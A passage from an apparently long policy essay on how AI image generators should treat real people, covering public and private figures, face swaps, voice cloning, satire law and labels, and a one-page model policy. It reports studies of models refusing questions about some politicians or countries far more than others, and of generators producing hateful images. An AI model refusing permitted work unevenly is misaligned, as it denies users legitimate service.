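Everyone else, and anyone under 18, is a private individual. American defamation law similarly distinguishes people who are famous in general from people who have entered one particular dispute. A reviewer who approves a picture should write down the public role that justified it. If the reviewer cannot name one, the person is private.

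**Local officials.** A mayor or town councillor is a public figure even if only 2,000 people know her name, because she makes decisions that bind others. The clerk who issues parking permits is a private individual. A head teacher is harder to classify. She runs a public institution, but nobody elected her, and the people most likely to request a mocking picture of her are her pupils. It is safer to treat her as private.

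**People caught in one news event.** A crash victim, a witness or a woman whose supermarket argument goes viral did not choose public attention, and remains private however widely the footage spreads. If the crash victim's father later leads a campaign for safer roads, he becomes a public figure on that subject. A crime suspect with no public role should also count as private, since viewers could mistake a fake picture of the crime for evidence.

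**Influencers.** Some people with large online audiences rarely appear in the news, so reviewers need another sign of fame. A developer could treat anyone with more than 100,000 followers on one platform as a public figure. The threshold is arbitrary and followers can be bought, but two reviewers will get the same answer. Someone who posts holiday photos to 3,000 followers is a private individual, even if anyone can view the account.

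A footballer's brother or a singer's former husband does not become a public figure through that relationship. But a president's wife who gives campaign speeches has taken on a public role of her own, and users may depict her in that role.

Politicians' children are private individuals until they turn 18, and afterwards unless they take on a public role. Appearing on stage at a parent's rally does not change this, because the parent made that choice. Child actors and young athletes are famous in their own right, but their age should still protect them. OpenAI's 2025 rule for its image generator also gave age priority over fame.

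### When the system cannot tell

A system will often be unsure whether a person is public or private, and it should then treat them as private, because here too a wrong refusal does far less harm than a wrong approval. A user who is refused a picture of a little-known councillor can ask for a picture of an invented councillor instead.

This default is biased because a model trained mostly on English text will recognise a member of the US Congress more readily than a governor in Mozambique. People in Mozambique will therefore get more refusals when they comment on their own politicians. A user who is refused should be able to reply with the official's name and office, which the developer can check on a government website.

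When someone's age is unclear, treating them as a child is safer, but it also means that some young-looking adults will face restrictions meant for children. The classifier OpenAI built for uploads in 2025 labelled borderline cases as children. In OpenAI's tests, it correctly identified 97 per cent of lifelike children but only 78 per cent of lifelike adults.

If a prompt gives only a shared name, such as "John Smith", there may be no particular person to protect. If it names John Smith of a certain school, he is identifiable even when the model invents the face, and the private-individual rule should apply.

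### Why an uploaded photo is riskier than a name

A model prompted with just a name can draw a good likeness only of people whose pictures were in its training data, and most of those people are famous. If the user uploads a photo, the model can copy the face of someone who wasn't in that data. Anyone who has ever appeared in a class photo or on a company website can become a target, and the person making the picture is likely to be someone the target knows.

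An opt-out list can do little about this. A private individual has no reason to join it, and checking it would mean comparing every uploaded face with a database of people who asked for privacy. OpenAI prohibits users from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

Better models increase the risk. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises a generator that is "better at preserving the subjects in your reference photos", which helps a family making a Christmas card but also a bully making a fake. In the same announcement, OpenAI says its total output is more than 3 billion images a week, far too many for people to review. In the system card, OpenAI describes a check that analyses the upload and the prompt together. This is necessary because a portrait of a colleague and the prompt "in handcuffs, outside a courthouse" are each harmless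 alone, but together they can produce a fake picture of the colleague's arrest.

In July 2025, OpenAI required consent for every edit. That rule goes too far, because a user would need permission from everyone in a group photo before brightening it. A better rule would distinguish edits that improve a record of a real event from edits that invent a new scene.

### The rule on face swaps

The product should not place a private individual in a lifelike invented scene without their consent, because they cannot object in time and the picture may persuade others that the scene took place. Face swaps are the clearest case. The earlier rule already excludes sexual face swaps, even with consent, and this rule covers the rest, such as putting a neighbour's face on a man being arrested.

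In any face swap, sexual or not, reviewers should consider both the person whose face appears and the person whose body does. If a user puts a film star's face on the body of a stranger at a wedding, the image depicts a public figure and a private individual, who may still be recognisable from the dress or the other guests.

The rule needs a few narrow allowances:

- **The user's own picture.** People may put themselves in new scenes. The product can ask for a live selfie, compare it with the upload and then delete it.
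- **Corrections.** Users may crop a photo, improve the light, repair a damaged family portrait or remove a stranger from the background, provided the result does not misrepresent what anyone was doing.
- **Consent from the person shown.** A friend can approve a picture through a link, much as Sora's users chose who could depict them.
- **Harmless drawings.** A cartoon of a friend as an astronaut is allowed without consent, because nobody will take it for a record of real life.

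Requiring a selfie will annoy users who only want to see themselves on a beach. A developer could drop the requirement and allow harmless lifelike scenes of anyone in an upload. Most of these pictures would hurt nobody, which is a serious argument for the looser rule, but the developer would have to decide which invented scenes are harmless for people it knows nothing about. A picture of a man holding a glass of beer is harmless for most men but could be disastrous for a recovering alcoholic or a strict Muslim.

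Drawings need a limit too, since a cartoon can be used to bully someone as easily as a photo. In any style, the product should refuse to show a private individual as injured, drunk, soiled, begging or committing a crime, or with their body or disability exaggerated for ridicule. Reviewers can check the finished picture for these.

### Six requests

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a friend's photo into a birthday card that shows him as a superhero | Allow as a drawing; a lifelike version needs his consent | Private individual, harmless scene |
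| Show a classmate crying in the canteen, covered in food | Refuse in any style | Private individual, humiliating scene |
| Make a screenshot in which a named colleague admits to stealing | Refuse | Invented words that others may take as evidence |
| Put the user on the moon | Allow after a live selfie | The user's own picture |
| Remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photo | Allow | Correction |
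| Show a senator's 15-year-old daughter at a party with her father's donors | Refuse | Private because of her age |

The rule limits what the user can put on the birthday card. Because the card is a surprise, the friend cannot consent beforehand, so the user has to accept a drawing. The rule also bars a drawing of the friend drunk, even if he would have laughed at it, because the developer cannot distinguish this user from one who wants to embarrass a colleague. The user can still make a funny card by showing the friend in a superhero costume.

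The classmate's case is easy to decide, but a policy that covers only deception would miss it. Everyone at the school may know that the picture is fake and still share it, so a "made with AI" label would not help her.

The colleague's screenshot identifies him by name and perhaps by a small profile picture, and it can get him fired. Hongkiat's *ChatGPT Image 2.0 Is Making Fake Screenshots More Convincing* describes how generated screenshots now look as though they came from a real device. A policy on real people should therefore cover invented messages, emails and documents as well as pictures. The same screenshot with made-up names is acceptable, for example in a training course on workplace fraud.

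### Voice cloning

A voice clone imitates a particular person's speech, usually from a recording. The actor Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like her, though OpenAI had hired another actor. FIRE, a free speech organisation, notes that earlier cases brought by the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits, under American law on the commercial use of a person's identity, show that an imitation can still make a person identifiable. A content policy should therefore depend on whose voice listeners will recognise, not on how the developer produced it. That law protects only likenesses with monetary value, so it offers little to private individuals, and the policy has to fill the gap. A product should clone a private individual's voice only with the speaker's consent, which it can check by having the speaker read a new, randomly chosen sentence aloud. People who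 have lost their voices to illness cannot do this, so they need a separate procedure that lets them use old recordings, perhaps with confirmation from a clinic.

### Impersonation for fraud

Fraudulent material often looks respectable. A fake video of a bank's chief executive recommending an investment contains nothing violent, sexual or insulting, and the executive's fame makes it more persuasive. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit fraud and impersonation, but its Sora 2 system card says some deceptive material is hard for classifiers to detect because it depends on context. The policy should therefore list specific content that reviewers can recognise. The product should refuse lifelike material in which a real person, public or private, asks for money or passwords, endorses a product or gives official instructions they never gave. It should also refuse realistic identity documents in a real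 person's name. Companies that want an AI version of their own spokesperson can get that person's consent and use a business account, where the developer can check the company and the consent. These rules will block some honest projects, such as a bank's video warning about fake investment advice, but the bank can use an invented executive.

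## Satire of public figures

A cartoon of a prime minister as a toddler throwing toys is unflattering, shows something that never happened and was made without the prime minister's consent. A harassment rule that forbids "mocking" a real person, as OpenAI's did in 2022, would block it. So would a misinformation rule that forbids false pictures of politicians. Satire therefore needs its own rule, because otherwise reviewers must either refuse political cartoons or ignore the written policy.

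American courts have spent decades deciding which mockery the First Amendment protects. The amendment limits governments, not companies, so a developer may lawfully refuse any joke. The rulings are still useful because judges had to consider which standards people can apply consistently, and anyone writing a content policy must do the same.

### Offensiveness as a test

In 1983 Hustler, an American pornographic magazine, printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari. In real Campari advertisements of the time, celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking it. In Hustler's version, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously.

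A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The US Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress over a caricature unless the caricature contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

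Falwell had argued that the advertisement was too "outrageous" to count as an ordinary political cartoon. The Court agreed that it compared poorly with one, and said that public debate would probably lose little without it if a principled standard could separate the two. But the Court doubted that such a standard exists, because jurors would judge outrageousness by their own tastes. Content reviewers would do the same if asked whether a picture is "offensive" or "degrading". Joanne Jang of OpenAI made a similar point in her 2025 post about the policy for ChatGPT's image generator, where she described her team's attempt to separate discomfort that came from personal opinion from a risk of real harm.

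The Court also observed that cartoonists have long exploited physical traits, such as Abraham Lincoln's gangling posture and Theodore Roosevelt's teeth. A policy can forbid ridicule of a private individual's body, but extending that ban to presidents would prohibit much political caricature.

Hustler won *Falwell* because no reader could believe the interview, so the ruling does not protect believable falsehoods. An AI generator can now make an equally absurd script look and sound like a genuine recording, and courts have only recently begun to deal with such recordings.

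### California's law and the fake Harris advertisement

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a fake advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal, and in September California enacted AB 2839.

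The law let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election material sue the people who distributed it, mainly during the 120 days before an election. Satire was exempt if it carried a disclaimer throughout the video, in type at least as large as any other text on the screen.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) notes that the disclaimer would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez permanently barred California from enforcing the law against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. In the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California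 Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reports that a second California election deepfake law was struck down the same month.

Several of Mendez's objections also apply to a company's policy. AB 2839 covered material "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, but a fake video of a candidate promising open borders might attract some voters and repel others. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video, even though that video had prompted the law. A company should be concerned if its staff cannot apply a rule to the case that led them to write it.

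Mendez also faulted the law for punishing fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.

The judge acknowledged the danger. His order mentions the calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. It also records that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' own satire for genuine content, so a developer cannot assume that satire never deceives anyone.

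### Minnesota's election law and the missing label

A 2023 Minnesota law, separate from the state's nudification ban, makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's copy of the Harris video.

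Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in January 2025 that Kohls had no standing to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law, because he had labelled his video as parody and it would not deceive anyone, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The Eighth Circuit agreed on 9 February 2026. The judges wrote that Kohls's labelled videos "are not deep fakes under the statute", but that the law arguably did cover Franson's copy, which had no label, according to passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

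The court still refused to suspend the law for Franson, because she had waited 16 months before asking. Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing it during the lawsuit (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional. In Hawaii, The Babylon Bee won an injunction against a similar law in January 2026.

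The same video was thus lawful parody on one account and possibly a crime on another. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which Kohls's lawyers filed, explains that the word "PARODY" was in the YouTube title but not in the video, so it disappeared when other people reposted the file. The lawyers argued from this that Kohls still risked prosecution, since the law's definition depends on how realistic a video is and has no exception for labels. They have a point, because a title does not make a cloned voice any less convincing. For developers, this means a label protects viewers only if it is part of the picture or the sound.

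### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union requires labels but does not ban the material. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell viewers when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, and a hidden mark is not enough. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

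Private users are not deployers, so they have no duty to label a deepfake they post on social media, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. Many political jokes come from such users, and the only mark on those jokes may be one the developer built in.

Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines of 20 July, a deepfake must closely resemble people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone in the foreseeable audience. An elephant driving a car and a cartoon of a historical event both fall outside the definition. A photographic look makes material more likely to count as a deepfake but is not decisive. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that "could exist" widens the definition considerably, while considering what audiences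 expect narrows it.

If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" satirical work, the deployer must still disclose that the material is artificial, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The guidelines describe satire as work that uses humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. Under their strict reading of "evidently", the audience must be able to recognise the satire from its style, from where it appears or from what people expect there. Ambiguous material needs the ordinary label, as does work that combines information with humour.

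One of the Commission's examples of satire is an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. A picture of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical or similar purpose, does not qualify.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 that gives practical advice on labels (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). For satire on a website, the label may sit beside the video instead of on it, as the word "PARODY" did with Kohls's video. This placement accommodates the satirist, but the guidelines do not expect deployers to plan for sharing beyond their foreseeable audience, so a compliant label can be lost the first time someone reposts the video.

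### Visible features instead of intent

Minnesota's law depends on the intent of the person who shares the fake, and the EU guidelines depend partly on the audience. A developer doesn't know the intent or the audience when a user requests a picture. For example, the same lifelike image of a governor accepting cash can be a joke on a magazine cover but be taken as evidence of bribery in an anonymous post.

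A policy can rely instead on features that a reviewer can see or hear in the output, together with the date.

| Feature | What the reviewer checks | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature or photorealism | Whether it looks like a drawing or like a photo or recording | Drawings get the most freedom |
| Possible or impossible scene | Whether the scene could physically have happened | Lifelike versions of impossible scenes are usually acceptable |
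| Invented quotation | Whether the person appears to speak or write words they never used | Refuse in a lifelike form |
| News format | Whether it copies a real news organisation's name, logo or layout | Refuse |
| Nearness to an election | Whether the person is a candidate in a vote within 90 days | Possible scenes only as drawings |
| Lasting label | Whether the mark is inside the picture or sound | Required for all lifelike satire |

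No single feature is enough. A drawing can give the wrong polling date, and someone can crop the impossible part out of a photo.

### The rule

The product may mock public figures for their public conduct, in any style and without their consent. It refuses the following:

- realistic nude or sexual depictions;
- lifelike material that shows a possible but invented event or statement which the person would have to explain if it were genuine, such as a crime;
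- lifelike endorsements of real products, companies or candidates, and false voting information in any style;
- threats, in any style;
- attacks on someone's race, religion, disability or family instead of their conduct, in any style.

Lifelike satire must carry a mark that stays on when the content is shared. The policy bars lifelike depictions of public figures who have joined the opt-out list, but people who hold or seek office cannot opt out of drawings.

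**Public conduct.** Reviewers can presume that mockery of an office holder concerns the office unless the picture attacks something on the list. They do not have to find the joke funny or fair, or work out which decision it mocks. The list has to cover drawings, because a cartoon can be as hateful as a photo. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested how readily image generators produce hateful pictures with animal characters. Of 14,250 requests, 88.3 per cent produced a hateful image. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the most cautious model, still complied with about two thirds of the text-only requests.

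A politician's conduct is not always easy to separate from their person. Voters may reasonably care whether an 82-year-old president can stay awake in meetings, and cartoonists will draw him in a rocking chair. The policy should allow jokes about the age and stamina of people who hold or seek office, but not jokes about a particular illness or disability.

**Nudity.** The earlier rule on sexual images already covers nude satirical images of public figures. It is stricter than American law on satire, since the Supreme Court protected Hustler's sexual parody of Jerry Falwell. But that parody was a written interview, which did not give readers the impression of seeing Falwell undressed.

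**Believable falsehoods.** The Supreme Court noted in *Falwell* that a false statement of fact can damage a reputation in ways that corrections do not easily repair. To apply this part of the rule, reviewers can imagine that the picture is genuine and ask whether a journalist could fairly demand an explanation. For example, a journalist could demand one from a minister asleep in parliament but not from a president eating an ice cream. The test is not perfectly objective, but it has reviewers judge the event in the picture instead of applying their own taste.

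Satirists have a serious objection to this rule, because much modern satire depends on realism. Kohls's video works because it sounds like Harris, and a cartoon voice would ruin it. Many people who make political jokes today also cannot draw, so they could not turn to drawn caricature instead. The rule would stop a general-purpose voice generator from making Kohls's video, although a federal court has treated the video as protected speech.

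A developer could instead allow cloned speech with a spoken notice. In 2024 Mendez considered it reasonable for an audio recording to carry a notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes, though he later struck down that part of AB 2839 as well. But people share short clips, and a 20-second extract might contain none of the notice. Refusal is therefore the better default for a product open to everyone. A satirical programme with an editor who is responsible for what it broadcasts could get wider permission by contract.

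**Endorsements.** The impersonation rule already bars lifelike fake endorsements of products, and a fake endorsement of a candidate can mislead voters in the same way. But the parody advertisement is a classic form of satire, and the rule would block lifelike versions of both Hustler's Campari page, which used Falwell's picture and a real brand, and Kohls's video. Satirists can avoid the ban by drawing the figure or inventing the brand, which usually preserves a joke about the politician but weakens one about the company.

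**Voting information.** Someone who goes to the polls a day late cannot vote, and a reviewer can check a date or an address against an official website. Mendez singled out this kind of falsehood as one that a narrower law might cover. A ban on false voting information also catches the old joke in which one party's supporters remind the other party's to vote on Wednesday, but that is a small loss.

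**Threats.** Political cartoons have long depicted violence, and a ban on all violence would exclude a drawing of a chancellor crushed by her own budget. The product should refuse material that calls for an attack on a public figure, reveals where the person lives or will be, or realistically depicts the person's injury or death. An artist who wants a lifelike image of a wounded president to protest a war would have to paint it or choose another symbol. This restriction is justified because a realistic picture of a murdered politician can frighten the politician and cause panic if people believe it.

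The mark should survive sharing. In a picture, it should overlap the figure, because anyone can crop out a mark in the corner. In audio, it should play at the start and repeat. The developer should also add the machine-readable mark, so that social networks can detect the picture and label it themselves.

Better wording can partly address the complaint that labels spoil the joke. AB 2839 required satirists to state that they had manipulated the material "for purposes of satire or parody", which amounts to explaining the joke. From a small "AI" label, viewers learn only how the picture was made. The label's size also matters, and Mendez cited an earlier ruling against a warning that would have taken up a fifth of an advertisement.

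Even a small mark will weaken deadpan satire that needs the audience to believe it for a few seconds. The mark also won't stop someone determined to deceive, who can use another tool. It mainly protects against careless sharing, which is how the Harris video lost its label.

### Eight pairs

In each pair below, only one feature changes.

| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
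| Style | President as a baby, drawn as a cartoon: allow | The same baby in the style of a news photo: allow with a mark |
| Possibility | Lifelike governor taking cash from a dragon: allow with a mark | The governor taking it from a lobbyist: refuse |
| Voice | Cartoon candidate boasting of her failures in a stock voice: allow | The same cartoon with a clone of her voice: refuse |
| News format | "Mayor sells town hall to himself" on the front page of an invented newspaper: allow | The same page under a real newspaper's name: refuse |
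| Date | Lifelike candidate struggling with a giant hamburger, a year before the vote: allow with a mark | The same picture a week before the vote: only as a drawing |
| Voting information | Cartoon election official asleep on a ballot box: allow | The same cartoon with the wrong polling date: refuse |
| Threat | Cartoon taxpayers chasing a minister with pitchforks: allow | The same cartoon with the minister's home address: refuse |
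| Target | Cartoon minister as a leech on the state budget: allow | The same leech wearing symbols of the minister's religion: refuse |

A photorealistic image of the president as a baby is allowed because nobody will believe it shows a real event. The baby should be dressed, since the figure is a lifelike child. A news-style photo of the adult president crying on the floor of his office would be different, because that could have happened and he would have to explain it.

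The dragon pair is harder because both pictures accuse the governor of corruption. The dragon picture is allowed because viewers will understand it as somebody's opinion of the governor, as they would a cartoon, while the lobbyist picture is not allowed because it looks like proof. Cropping out the dragon would leave a picture of the governor holding cash, so the mark has to overlap the governor.

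The policy refuses a cartoon that uses a clone of a candidate's voice. The drawing is obviously not a recording, but anyone can extract the audio, which could then be mistaken for real speech. A stock voice can read the same script and keep the criticism of the candidate.

The ban on real newspapers' names protects readers who see only a screenshot, but it also prevents fair parody of the newspaper itself. A visibly altered name solves most of that problem, because readers can recognise the target and still see that the page is a spoof.

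The picture of the candidate with the hamburger is normally acceptable because it gives the candidate nothing to explain. In the last 90 days before a vote, the period used in Minnesota's law, the product should refuse every lifelike image of a candidate in a scene that could happen, including flattering ones. A fake photo of a candidate rescuing a child from a river may win more votes than the hamburger picture would lose, and a rule against only unflattering images would repeat California's mistake. This restriction limits satire when voters are paying most attention, which is a strong reason to keep allowing drawings and impossible scenes. It also requires an election calendar for every country the product serves, with updates when a government calls an early vote.

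### Whether labels help

The fake Harris advertisement suggests that people may not always recognise AI satire, but it is only one case. Controlled experiments have mostly examined labels on serious political material, so a developer has to infer what the results mean for satire.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested labels on political deepfake videos with 204 participants. Labels helped people tell real statements from fake ones, and they helped most when the viewer disliked the speaker. Participants who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling the two apart. Republicans rated the fake statements as more believable than Democrats or independents did. If labels work the same way on satire, they will help the politician's supporters least, though those supporters may also be the least inclined to believe an insulting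 fake.

Knowing that AI made something does not necessarily weaken its message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read political messages about policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the researchers found no evidence that the labels significantly changed how persuasive the messages were. This result may not apply to fake photos, which have no independent value as evidence, whereas a written argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Still, the result suggests that a small "AI" mark need not destroy a satirist's political point.

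A label's wording affects how people judge the person who made the material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research in which participants correctly understood "AI Generated" but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. Those words would be unfair to satire that isn't meant to mislead. The paper also describes a study in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones.

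Labels also affect genuine material. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that politicians may dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated, and that wrong labels can damage reputations. A developer that marks its own output avoids wrong labels because it knows what its system made, but it can do little about a politician who lies about a real recording.

The experiments support labeling satirical images as an easy extra protection. They do not show that a label makes it safe to generate a believable fake picture of a public figure committing a crime, so the policy should prohibit such pictures even when they are labeled.

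### Equal treatment of parties

A satire rule loses legitimacy if the product mocks one party's politicians but protects another's. Studies of text models give reason to check for this bias. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused to answer 35.6 per cent of questions about negative aspects of Biden's policies, compared with 16.9 per cent for Trump's. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declined to predict Kamala Harris's favourability ratings but predicted Trump's.

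*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) found a similar difference in Britain when it tested which members of parliament text models would refuse to write disinformation about. Three models refused often enough to compare. On average, they refused most often for female Labour members and least often for male Conservatives. This may have causes other than a political decision by the developers. For example, women in politics receive more sexual abuse online, and safety training may have made the models more careful about them. Even so, Conservatives are unlikely to be satisfied with that explanation if a product will mock only their party.

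These models are all old, and none of the three studies measured satire or pictures. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) tested image generators, but compared countries instead of parties. OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 refused 72 per cent of political prompts about China in simplified Chinese, 52 per cent about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50 per cent about Russia in Russian, but under 17 per cent for English-speaking countries. The researchers counted a prompt as refused only after up to 25 failed attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Google's Imagen 3 refused none of the prompts, which shows that such a gap is avoidable. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused less overall, though politics was still among the most affected subjects.

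The written rule does not mention parties or countries, so such a gap would come from the model or the classifier. A developer can find it by running each of the eight pairs with the names of politicians from rival parties and several countries, then comparing the refusals.

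## Wording the rule so that different reviewers decide alike

Under the satire rule, reviewers ask whether a journalist could fairly demand an explanation if the picture were genuine. Two careful reviewers can disagree about a picture of a minister in tears. Unless the rule settles such cases, the user's result depends on which reviewer or model handles the request.

Companies have often responded by writing longer policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the content policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They argue that nobody can keep so much text in mind for every post. But they also found that the right kind of detail helps. Adding specific rules and exceptions to Bluesky's short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that AI models flagged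 and brought the models' decisions closer to those of human annotators.

### The parts of a rule

A complete entry in a content policy has seven parts. The table uses the rule on fake endorsements as an example.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which material the rule covers | Still images that the product makes or edits |
| Definitions | What each term means | "Endorse" means appear to recommend |
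| Tests in a fixed order | What the reviewer checks, and when | Is the person real? Is the image lifelike? Does the person endorse a real product, company or candidate? |
| Outcomes | What follows from each answer | Three times yes: refuse. Any no: go to the next rule |
| Exceptions | Which cases escape the rule | The person has agreed, and a business account makes the request |
| Precedence | Which rule wins in a conflict | A refusal under another rule still stands |
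| Examples | Where the line runs | Refuse a lifelike actor recommending a real bank; allow the same actor with an invented bank |

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a model that applies other companies' policies, recommends a similar structure. It calls for short examples close to the line, some that violate the policy and some that don't. It also warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", because they leave the reader to decide when the rule applies. The policy should send truly ambiguous cases to a person.

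The tests should rely on things a reviewer can see. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) wrote dozens of policies to train a small moderation model, and left out every criterion that required guessing the author's intentions or checking whether a claim was true. A policy on real people cannot be quite so strict, since someone has to check the polling date given in a cartoon about an election, but it can limit such checks to facts with an official source.

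The order matters because most hard requests fall under more than one rule. A reviewer who starts with the satire rule sees a joke about a minister, while one who starts with the nudity rule sees a naked woman. AI models also find it difficult to work out how rules interact. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them. One rule may override another, apply only if another condition is true, or change the threshold for another. The best of ten models scored 64.8 out of 100 at identifying these relations. Models were about equally poor at recognising when a case lacked the information needed for a decision, and giving them explicit rules did not reliably fix that. A fixed order spares reviewers and models much of this work, but the policy still needs a procedure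 for cases that lack necessary information.

### A one-page model policy

The following text covers still images from a general-purpose generator. Video, voice and writing would need entries of their own.

**Policy on people in still images**

This policy applies to every still image the product generates or edits. Reviewers judge the finished image together with the prompt and any upload, and ignore the purpose the user gives.

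**Definitions**

- *Identifiable:* somebody could recognise the person from the image, the prompt or the upload. Treat every lifelike face in an upload as real.
- *Lifelike:* looks like a photograph, even a bad one.
- *Intimate parts:* bare genitals, pubic area, anus or buttocks, and the bare breasts of anyone who appears to be a woman or is known to live as one. Parts that show through clothing count as bare.
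- *Public figure:* an adult who holds, has held or seeks public office; whom strangers widely know and independent news outlets have covered repeatedly; who has more than 100,000 followers on one platform; or who has joined a public controversy, but only in images about it. Everyone else is a private individual.
- *Consent:* the person's own agreement to this image, confirmed through the product.

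**Tests.** Take them in order and stop at the first refusal.

1. Does anyone who is, or looks, under 18 appear nude or in a sexual act or pose? Refuse and alert the child safety team.
2. Does a lifelike image show an identifiable adult with intimate parts visible, in a real or imitated sexual act, under threat of sexual violence, or in underwear or a bikini that the upload does not show? Refuse, even with consent.
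3. Does the image show any other sexual act, or a lifelike nude of an invented adult? Refuse.
4. Is a private individual identifiable? Refuse a lifelike invented scene without that person's consent. In any style, refuse to show the person naked, injured, drunk, soiled, begging, committing a crime, mocked for their body, or with invented words that others could take as genuine.
5. Is a public figure identifiable? In any style, refuse threats, false voting information, the name or layout of a real news organisation, and attacks on race, religion, disability or family. In lifelike images, also refuse endorsements of real products, companies or candidates; possible events or statements that the person would have to explain; any possible scene of a candidate in the 90 days before the vote; and anyone on the opt-out list.
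6. Has no test led to a refusal? Allow the image, and put the AI mark across any lifelike public figure.

Plain, labelled health or education diagrams that show no real person are exempt from tests 1 and 3. Edits that correct a real photo without changing what anyone in it was doing are exempt from tests 4 and 5.

**Precedence.** A refusal under one test outweighs a pass under another. Apply tests 4 and 5 to each person separately. If you cannot tell whether someone is a public figure, treat them as private. In test 1, one sign that someone is a minor is enough to treat them as one. Send other unclear cases to a senior reviewer.

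**Examples**

| Allow | Refuse |
|---|---|
| A friend as a knight, in a cartoon | The same scene as a photo, without his consent |
| A naked finance minister hiding behind a tiny budget, in a drawing | The same scene as a photo |
| A mayor riding a giant snail to work, as a photo | The mayor asleep at the wheel of her car, as a photo |

Writing the rules on one page makes gaps between them easier to spot. The earlier rule on sexual images of real people covers only lifelike ones, and the list of humiliating scenes for private individuals did not mention nudity. A reviewer who followed both would have approved a nude sketch of a classmate. Test 4 therefore includes the word "naked", which also prevents a user from getting a nude drawing of herself.

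### Four mixed requests

**A user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a nude pencil portrait of her.** The colleague shows no sign of being under 18, so the request passes test 1. It passes test 2 if the result really looks drawn, and test 3 because there is no sexual act. It fails test 4 because she is a private individual and the portrait would show her naked.

**A user asks for a photo of the prime minister giving the user's neighbour a medal for the worst parking in the street.** Nothing in it is sexual, so the reviewer goes straight to test 4. The photo is not allowed, because the neighbour is private, the scene is invented and he has not agreed to it. The prime minister's public role does not change this, because the policy applies to each person separately. As a cartoon, the same joke passes both tests, because bad parking is not on the list for private individuals and the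 prime minister is only handing out a medal.

A user asks for **a photo of a female finance minister in a bikini made of banknotes** to mock her spending. This is legitimate satire, but the reviewer reaches test 2 first and has to refuse. A drawing would pass tests 2 and 3, test 4 does not apply to a minister, and nothing in test 5 prohibits it.

A user requests a photo of a baker catching an airliner in a butterfly net. The baker leads a campaign against a new runway. The request passes the first three tests. At test 4, the reviewer decides whether the baker is private. He counts as a public figure here because he chose to join the controversy and the picture is about it. The request passes test 5 because the scene is impossible and leaves him nothing to explain. The product makes the picture and marks it. If the net held his former wife instead, the picture would have nothing to do with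 the runway, and test 4 would protect them both.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

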